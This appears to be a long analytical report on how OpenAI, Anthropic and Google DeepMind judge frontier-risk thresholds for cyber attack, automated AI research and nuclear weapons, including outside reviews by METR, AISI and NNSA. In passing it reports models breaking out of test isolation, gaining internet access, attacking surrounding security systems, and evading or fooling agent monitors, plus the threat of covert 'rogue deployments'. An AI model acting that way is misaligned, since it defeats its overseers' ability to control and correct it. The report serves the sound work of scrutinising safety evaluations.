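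OpenAI withheld some of Astra's hacking ability from the public. At first it let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work, and it planned to extend this access to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The ordinary version completes 2.4 per cent of requests for working demonstrations of software flaws, while the Daybreak Blue version completes 92 per cent. Much of the protection against misuse therefore depends on how well OpenAI checks who its users are.

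### Evidence from engineers and security specialists

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates automated tests from assessments led by security experts. Irregular, the security company that had tested GPT-5.5, describes its work on Astra in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The British government's AISI published its result in December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). All three compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High.

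| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code | OpenAI | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Attacking real software and devices | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Carrying out attacks with many stages | Irregular | 27% | 59% |
| Evading detection | Irregular | 51% | 52% |
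| Taking over a hardened company network | AISI | No runs | Every completed run |

OpenAI's automated tests showed a large improvement, but they could not show that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The company names cut scores for its biological tests but not for these cyber tests. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, partly because it had memorized some of the answers. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Machine learning engineers have the expertise to spot and replace a contaminated test, but test scores don't determine how well protected a system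 must be to count as hardened.

The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's in-house security experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts supervised Astra for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Without their check, OpenAI might have counted a success against a browser that was not properly hardened. Astra took full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

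Irregular was less sure that Astra could defeat hardened systems. It concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Irregular ran its own browser test with one of the browser's main defences switched off. Astra also failed all seven challenges that Irregular graded Elite, but the sample is small, and a model that solves a third of such challenges on average would still fail all seven about one time in 17. The grades were an imperfect guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model, since Astra solved 39 per cent of the Hard challenges but only 30 per cent of the Medium ones.

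The system card reports both Irregular's finding and the success against the official browser without reconciling them. Both could be right, because Irregular may mean something stricter by "fully hardened" than OpenAI does by "hardened", and the two groups used different targets and set-ups. But a threshold that depends on the word "hardened" needs a definition that both groups can apply.

OpenAI also didn't say which of the two conditions Astra had met. Its plain-language summary follows the first, which requires success against "many" critical systems. OpenAI's own experts reported on two targets, and Irregular reported serious flaws in phones, databases and other software. None of the published tests involved the military or industrial systems that OpenAI cited to justify having a Critical level. The ruling was therefore an inference from a fairly small number of impressive attacks. I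 think the inference was sensible, because a model that can break into a current browser by itself can probably break into a lot of other software.

Outsiders could in principle check part of this evidence, because an attack on software can be tested and OpenAI reported the flaws to the products' maintainers. OpenAI withheld the products' names to protect users who had not yet installed fixes. Once most users have installed them, the maintainers could confirm what Astra found, but that would not settle whether two broken products and a few others amount to "many".

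### A British test three months later

In August OpenAI said it would work with government agencies to test Astra's abilities, but the only outside results on cyber capability in the system card came from Irregular. AISI published its results on 1 December, about three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two weeks after it released GPT-6.2 Astra. These results could confirm OpenAI's rulings, but they came too late to inform the public before either release.

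AISI's earlier network, which two models had completed in April, was small, weakly defended and full of deliberate flaws. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network to date, as a company network whose designers had worked through the likely attacks and put the design through a security review. They planted no way in, so a model had to find one they had not intended. AISI built its harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on cyber defence.

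GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of reliability, since a model with an 80 per cent success rate would succeed in all 12 runs only about 7 per cent of the time. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer".

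Three conditions of the test limit what the result shows. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is appropriate for testing a capability threshold but means the result doesn't show what the public could do with the released version. The other two conditions affect the measure of ability itself. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, and it is hard to know how much this helped without repeating the test. There were also no defenders watching the network. This may matter more, because Irregular found that Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection and succeeded only about half the time.

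AISI concluded that both models could take over a more secure network without human help, and that hacking ability had advanced rapidly since April. These findings support OpenAI's Critical rating. The test fits the second condition quite well, because the network was hardened and the models did original security research to get through it. It also separated a High model from two Critical ones, which few other tests had done so clearly. But both models take over the network every time, so AISI will need a harder one to measure their successors.

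Inside OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The government's specialists helped to design a test and then advised the public, but they had no part in the ruling. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

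### Whether the threshold came too late

Before August, the framework's only instruction for a Critical cyber model was to halt development until OpenAI had set a standard for its safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not done so when Astra arrived.

Astra already existed when the company had to devise most of the protections for its development. The company isolated training and testing more strictly from the internet and its other networks, and encrypted stored copies of the model. It let staff use Astra only after the model had passed tests of its behaviour, and restricted their use at first. It also extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. For the public version, it added a similar monitor that can stop a task, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests more often. In tests designed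 to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The rule to halt development may never have taken effect. Until 1 September, OpenAI had concluded only that it could not rule out Critical, and when it decided that Astra had reached that level, it also decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls throughout. OpenAI wrote the standard, met it and judged the result within four weeks, and outsiders had no published version to check its actions against.

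There is a good case that the early warning nevertheless worked as intended. OpenAI announced its concern within a day, before it had proof and while the model was still unreleased. It delayed parts of Astra's development, which was expensive, and limited access to the most dangerous abilities. Under the framework, OpenAI had to start work on safeguards as soon as a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, and it did. It had already been strengthening its defences against human misuse with each High model since February. A detailed list of Critical safeguards written in 2025 might also have been out of date by the time anyone needed it.

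This argument is convincing for the release but less so for development. OpenAI says the Hugging Face break-in prompted the two-week pause in training and the first round of stricter controls. The finding about Astra came soon afterwards and led the company to strengthen those controls further. Without the break-in, OpenAI might have reached August with much weaker isolation and monitoring, and it is unclear how much it could have fixed in four weeks.

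OpenAI had anticipated something like the break-in in its framework, warning under the High level that a model able to bypass isolation or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But only "large-scale internal deployment" required safeguards against a model acting on its own, and the models broke out during a test. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the main failure was running capable models without equivalent protection, and setting Critical somewhat lower would have helped only if it had also changed how OpenAI ran its tests.

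A capability threshold also doesn't measure whether a model will misbehave. OpenAI later built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did, so the less capable model was more dangerous in this respect. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable everywhere. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had also reported that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try, which is a weakness in one of the main protections OpenAI introduced in August.

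OpenAI soon had to strengthen its new protections. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since run its frontier training without a live internet connection, and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

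These measures could form the basis of a Critical standard, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have added them to its Preparedness Framework. Until it does, the published rule for a third Critical model will be the same as for Astra, and the company will again have to decide what counts as sufficient after it has built the model.

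## Automated AI research: a threshold judged by the company's own staff

OpenAI relied on security specialists to find out whether Astra could break into well-defended software. A company can ask its own researchers whether a model can do AI research, since the model would be taking over their job. Hardly anyone outside the frontier companies knows that job as well, but the researchers have a conflict of interest. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk from automated AI research, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

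### From copying themselves to doing research

The first autonomy thresholds dealt with models that might escape. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped its 2023 trigger for models that could copy themselves and added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. It worried that progress might become too fast for anyone to evaluate new risks as they appeared. It also thought that a model able to do AI research might soon be able to do research in other fields.

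Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) explains these fears in more detail. An authoritarian state that used AI to improve its AI could gain a sudden lead in weapons and surveillance. Models with dangerous goals could end up doing the research themselves. Faster AI progress would also bring forward the other dangers the company tracks. Anthropic thinks more could be at stake here than in any of its other threat models, though it has no consensus on how likely such an outcome is.

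Anthropic has reworded the threshold several times. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, one for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research and one for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, has a single threshold for models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Its examples of research fields include energy, robotics, weapons and AI, but for now Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess.

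The threshold therefore stopped referring to an entry-level researcher's job just as models were getting close to being able to do it. In the same month, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 might be approaching parity with entry-level researchers on well-defined tasks with clear success criteria.

### Sixteen answers

Anthropic could no longer tell from its tests whether Opus 4.6 was safely below the threshold. The model had saturated, or nearly saturated, most of an internal set of machine learning problems. A second internal set was partly based on scaled-down versions of Anthropic researchers' projects. A score below 0.6 on this set would have ruled out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The test's designer had chosen 0.6 by judgement, so a margin of 0.013 means little, but Anthropic could no longer use the test as evidence of safety. The company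 also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought, with low confidence, that the pace had been fairly steady for about a year.

That left the survey, in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether better tooling could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. To make the group more representative, Anthropic included people who maintain its infrastructure as well as researchers. Five of the 16 did not at first choose the lowest option. Anthropic questioned them again and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

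The staff also said the model couldn't manage an ambiguous, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They said it had "raw power" but lacked taste, and that it failed to revise its plans when it learned something new. Only people who had used the model for real research could have made these observations, which are better evidence than the count of answers.

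The count is weak evidence because the lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the model could replace an entry-level colleague, they would all have chosen that option, just as they would have if they had thought the chance was one in a thousand.

Anthropic could still have argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low despite a 40 per cent chance of a junior researcher being replaced, because much more would have to happen before a catastrophe. For the overall risk to be 1 in 1,000, the combined chance of those later events would have to be 1 in 400. Anthropic didn't estimate that chance, and Mowshowitz points out that it doesn't seem to have a strict definition of "very low" either.

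The small sample adds uncertainty. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and all of them had said no straight away, up to about 17 per cent of its technical staff could have disagreed, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The five who first gave a higher answer were 31 per cent of the sample, which is compatible with about 11 to 59 per cent of the staff. Questioning only those five could also only move the result towards "no". Some of the other 11 may have misread the question too, but Anthropic reported no follow-up with them.

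### METR's review of the ruling

METR reviewed this part of the February report with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this.

METR considered the "<50%" option a significant fault and suggested adding a "<1%" option or letting people give any percentage. It also doubted that staff can judge how much AI affects their work, and especially how much better a model they have barely used might become with good tooling. It considered the small sample and the survey's wording minor faults. One table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people towards a low answer. METR also thought people might feel more pressure to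 give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five strongly, but it saw only summaries of what they said.

One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent, some of them only after a follow-up, and one did not answer. METR dropped the objection from a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

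Another objection was to Anthropic's argument that a model unable to fully automate AI research posed little risk for now. METR said that AI might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research, and that this could speed up progress enormously without full automation. The objection is strong because Anthropic's own threshold covers dramatic acceleration as well as full automation, and a question about replacing one junior employee doesn't measure acceleration.

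Anthropic had also treated models' ability to do AI research as an early warning for other fields. METR thought this was probably right, but it wanted an explicit argument backed by evidence, such as comparisons of models with human experts in each field. METR did not investigate the claim in depth because it lacks the relevant expertise in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or in cybersecurity.

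METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion largely because of other evidence. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do the work, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR said it would likely have disagreed without this evidence. But the evidence from public use did not exist before the model's release, so it could not have supported a decision to release it.

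The review also came late. METR began work on 6 March and published on 8 May, a month after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

### How well people judge AI's help

METR's doubts about the survey came from a trial it had run in 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects that they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers still believed it had cut the time by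 20 per cent.

This result is now out of date as a measure of AI tools, because the programmers used models from early 2025. In a follow-up METR described in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took about 4 per cent less. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

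The first trial is still relevant to Anthropic's survey because it shows how badly skilled people can misjudge their own work. Anthropic's staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30 and 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent. They may have been more accurate than the programmers in METR's trial, but nobody timed their work. Such errors need not favour the company, since staff who overrate a model's help will make it seem more dangerous than it is.

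A bigger survey would solve only part of the problem. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a page that collects METR's posts, METR surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers in early 2026 about how they use AI at work. For a yes-or-no question, a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 25 for a sample of 16. But if everybody misjudges how much AI helps them in the same way, surveying more people won't correct the error.

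Later tests support the reasons Anthropic's staff gave. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. These were projects where progress was easy to check, such as rebuilding an existing program or making code run faster. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement.

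### What a doubled pace means

Anthropic has since made its threshold more precise. Under the July 2026 version, a model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. A model can also cross it through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which means that progress has doubled or that Anthropic expects it to double. For this second route, it must also be plausible that automated research is responsible for much of the doubling and that the trend will lead to still faster progress.

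Progress here means growth in "effective" computing power, which combines the amount of computing used for training with how efficiently algorithms use it. In Anthropic's example, computing and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective computing grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of growth into one, so effective computing would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Automated AI research would probably speed up the two parts of this growth unequally, because a model can improve algorithms but can't quickly build chip factories or power stations. If computing still grew only threefold in a year, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold for the total to reach 81. At the ordinary rate of threefold a year, that improvement takes three years. Algorithmic progress would therefore have to triple its pace to double the overall pace. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers'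 productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. The survey's median estimate of a 100 per cent gain therefore doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, even if the estimate was right.

Anthropic sees the doubling as a possible early warning. The outcome it fears most, according to its August report as quoted by Mowshowitz, is growth of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in one year. At the normal pace of ninefold a year, a thousandfold gain takes a little over three years and a ten-billionfold gain about ten and a half. The threshold of two years' progress in one is therefore fairly close to the bottom of this range but far below the top. If faster progress leads to further acceleration, Anthropic may have little time between noticing a doubling and reaching the outcome it fears.

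The result also depends on the period over which Anthropic measures the pace. If a model arrives three months ahead of the trend, and all that lead appeared in the latest three months, progress doubled over those three months but was only a quarter faster than usual over the whole year. Anthropic takes its baseline from at least three generations of models but doesn't give a minimum period for the doubling.

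This problem arose almost immediately. Mythos Preview improved faster than the earlier trend, according to *Section 2*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on the model. Anthropic attributed the gain to advances by its human researchers and ruled in April that the threshold did not apply, though with less confidence than in its rulings on earlier models. The company's staff were thus judging how much of the gain was due to their own work rather than their tools.

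### Is there still a baseline without AI?

To apply the doubling test, Anthropic compares current progress with two baselines: the fastest extended progress it observed when AI contributed little to research, and the pace it would expect now if AI still contributed little. The first baseline is on record, but it dates from a period when AI companies were smaller and had less computing power. The second is an estimate, and Anthropic can no longer check it by watching its researchers work without AI. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, and a company that took these tools away for six months as a test would fall behind its competitors.

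METR's follow-up trial shows that even a small experiment is difficult. When programmers hold back the tasks they least want to do without AI, the tasks left are probably the ones where AI helps least. A company could require its staff to take part, but people who have worked with AI for two years may have reorganised their projects around it and become slower without it than they once were, in which case the comparison would exaggerate AI's contribution. It might be more practical to randomly assign research projects to either the newest model or one from a year earlier. This would measure how much AI's contribution has changed recently, which is much of what the threshold is meant to detect.

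In July 2026, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. This made the judgment less dependent on a hypothetical baseline. Suppose that growth would have fallen from ninefold to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools kept it at ninefold. AI would then be responsible for half of the progress, in the sense that 3 × 3 = 9, but the threshold would not be crossed.

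Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that if AI merely offsets a slowdown, the steady trend may well continue. This is reasonable, and outsiders can check a constant trend more easily than a hypothetical one. But the slowdown might have a temporary cause, such as a shortage of chips. Progress could then jump when the shortage ended, and Anthropic would not have counted the automation behind the jump as crossing the threshold beforehand. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

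### Lower confidence in August

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2. The company judged that the pace of progress had not doubled, but SiliconANGLE quotes it as saying "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. One reason was that its best internal tests no longer captured the models' gains. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic also saw signs that its models were getting faster at automated research.

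By then Anthropic had a new test, CoBench, made from problems its staff had already solved. A model has to find the root cause of each problem, and Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent.

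The test improves on the survey because Anthropic has named a score that would count against its ruling. But it covers only one part of research, finding out why an experiment failed. It doesn't cover deciding which experiment to run, where staff and METR had found models weakest. A model could therefore score 90 per cent and still be unable to run a research programme. Anthropic would then have a good reason to disregard its own cut score, and outsiders would have to decide whether to believe the company.

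Mowshowitz agreed that Claude could not yet replace the whole research staff, but he noted that substantial numbers of engineers were beginning to say it might fully replace junior employees within several months. Under the March 2025 wording, fully automating entry-level research would have crossed a threshold by itself. He also found it hard to reconcile Anthropic's fairly straight trend line with the speed of progress he saw.

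For the August report, Anthropic also looked at fields beyond AI, which partly addresses METR's complaint about the early-warning argument. This evidence was thin. The estimate of a 10 per cent speed-up in robotics came from one interviewee. People in biotechnology said physical bottlenecks limited what AI could do for them.

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it again rated the risk from automated research as low. It had rated the risk "very low" for Opus 4.6 in February. Anthropic said the new model was still well below its human researchers and that METR's outside testing was consistent with this. These judgments remain contentious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, titled the section on automated research in the next model "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

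### OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure different things

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for automated AI research. The table compares their most demanding versions with Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, Critical | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Replacing people | All of its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | A superhuman AI research scientist | Any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost |
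| Speeding up progress | Twice the usual pace | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Substantially faster than in the past |

OpenAI's speed threshold is much harder to meet than Anthropic's. If a normal year brings ninefold growth, five years' progress in one year would mean growth of about 59,000 times, well within the range Anthropic is most concerned about. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, High, for a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. This should give an earlier warning, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much the company would have to speed up to reach it.

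OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, gives figures on the company's own use of AI. In October its agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or more than half a million dollars over a working year.

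These figures describe the work more directly than a survey of opinions, but they don't show whether OpenAI has reached High. A good mid-career engineer would finish nearly all such tasks, so 46 per cent seems too low for High. But a researcher can set dozens of agents to work at once and keep only the successes. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. The rise from 23 to 46 per cent understates the models' improvement if researchers gave the agents harder tasks as the models improved, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks that the agents fail.

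Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress by October, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). An internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and investment.

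Both companies' findings could be right, because faster coding doesn't speed up the rest of research. Suppose researchers need 100 hours to get a result, and spend 40 writing code and 60 running experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, they need 64 hours, so research speeds up by a little over half. Even if the coding took no time at all, they would still need 60 hours. Such a company could let AI write nearly all its code without doubling its pace of research.

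But Google DeepMind soon gave a different account of its progress. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published by The News International on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have meant something less precise than the October report did. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each had a model that improved faster than the trend, and each attributed the gain to something other than AI. Both explanations may be correct, but outsiders can't check either without seeing how the company built the model.

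### Outsiders with a desk inside

METR began to get that kind of access in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies could decide which confidential facts METR disclosed but had no control over its conclusions. A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving model to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this much harder, because the monitors did not cover the researcher's planning notes and would have caught them almost immediately if they had.

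This work revisited the fear behind the 2023 threshold, that models might operate beyond human control. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

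In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likens them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they inspect. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has given up the veto it held over the spring review. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Four days later, Anthropic released its first models since that assessment, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026).

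In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR tests what models can do by themselves. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive or scheme against their developers. Transluce builds tools for investigating how models behave, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay can matter as much as a redaction when new models appear every few weeks, because a report on one model may come out after that model's successor.

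These arrangements suit the threshold for automated research well because the assessors have much of the staff's expertise in machine learning without the conflict of interest that comes from working for the company. With enough access, they could check whether a model's unexpected gains came from human ideas, extra computing power or AI.

They are less suited to other dangers. None of OpenAI's four assessors specialises in biology, and METR did not review the chemical and biological sections of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited publication rights than it gives METR.

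## Nuclear weapons: secret tests designed by government specialists

METR can review Anthropic's rulings on automated research because its staff know the work almost as well as Anthropic's do. But governments hold the relevant knowledge about nuclear weapons, and the law forbids officials to share it with people who lack clearance. In 2024 Anthropic therefore left testing its models for nuclear risks to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the American nuclear arsenal. By late 2026 there was no public sign that the tests were continuing, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer had a nuclear threshold.

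### Tests that the company cannot see

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A company that wrote questions about weapon design, with correct answers, might therefore create a document that its own staff were not allowed to read. It also couldn't find out whether the answers were correct, because the people who know can't confirm them. Storing such data requires special computer systems. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment for "Secret/Restricted Data", set up with Amazon Web Services.

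Anthropic says its formal partnership with NNSA began in February 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA's specialists began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet that April to find out whether people could use it to help develop a weapon. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

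Anthropic did not run its own tests for nuclear risk. Its May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 has many pages on biology but only a paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk. According to the report, NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" with the company, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results. At the time, Anthropic's weapons threshold still covered nuclear weapons.

Anthropic wrote the threshold, NNSA designed and ran the test, and Anthropic decided whether the model had crossed the threshold with only a summary of the result. A company may learn from a summary that it should worry, but it can do little to check the summary. If NNSA reported moderate concern, Anthropic's engineers wouldn't know how many dangerous answers the model had given, or whether better prompting would have produced more. They know more than NNSA about getting the best performance out of Claude,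 but they can't see where it failed in the test.

Anthropic could also decide when a model needed no new government tests. It arranged none for Claude Opus 4.1, which it considered only an incremental improvement on Opus 4. The company's own automated tests supported that view for biology, cyber attacks and autonomy, but it had no such tests for nuclear weapons. It was therefore assuming that the model's nuclear weapons capabilities had also improved only slightly.

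### A filter built from a list that NNSA could share

After a year of red teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a safeguard. NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about reactors, medicine or policy, and kept the list's classification level low enough for Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as harmful or benign.

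The two sides then had to test the classifier without NNSA revealing secrets or Anthropic revealing its users' conversations. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier's verdicts matched the intended labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process. Anthropic reported that in preliminary tests the classifier flagged 94.8 per cent of harmful prompts and no benign ones, and classified 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly.

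This test included few benign prompts. There were no false alarms, so every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. These errors made up 3.8 per cent of all prompts and 5.2 per cent of harmful ones, so about 73 per cent of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) must have been harmful. In a set of 300, only about 80 would have been benign. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 80 benign prompts could still have an actual false-alarm rate of nearly 4 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

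Even a much lower false-alarm rate would be a problem, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear topics has an innocent reason. If 100 out of a million such conversations were harmful, the classifier would catch about 95 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would also flag about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real conversations. Events in the Middle East had prompted people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these discussions. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught harmful prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who didn't know it was running. This was probably a fairer test than the artificial prompts, but Anthropic doesn't say how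 many of the red teamers' prompts the classifier missed.

The classifier's accuracy measures how well Anthropic can recognise dangerous conversations. It would be the same whether or not Claude could design a weapon, so it is no evidence about the capability threshold. Only NNSA's unpublished tests measure what the model can do.

### Whether there is a danger to test for

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon to be security theatre. According to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so Anthropic's classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

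A model trained only on the open literature might still help people design a nuclear weapon. In the 1960s, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience and no access to classified information to design one, and it judged their design credible. Other dangers don't involve designing a weapon. *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, which describes joint work on the subject by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of attackers who target facilities that process nuclear or radiological materials.

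But the Livermore experiment also suggests a better objection than Khlaaf's. A few physicists produced a credible design without AI sixty years ago, so design is probably not the main obstacle. An attacker also needs fissile material, which a chatbot can't supply and which takes a large industrial effort to make. A government capable of that already has its own physicists. A model could therefore contain detailed knowledge of nuclear weapons and add little to the danger. This may be why Anthropic removed nuclear weapons from its threshold in February 2026.

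NNSA could settle part of this dispute, since its specialists can tell whether Claude's answers come close to classified information. If the answers don't, NNSA could say so in one sentence, which would support Khlaaf and seem to reveal no secrets. But NNSA couldn't publish only reassuring results. If it publicly cleared three models and then said nothing about a fourth, people would infer that the fourth had done badly. NNSA would have to stay silent about every model or be prepared to announce a bad result.

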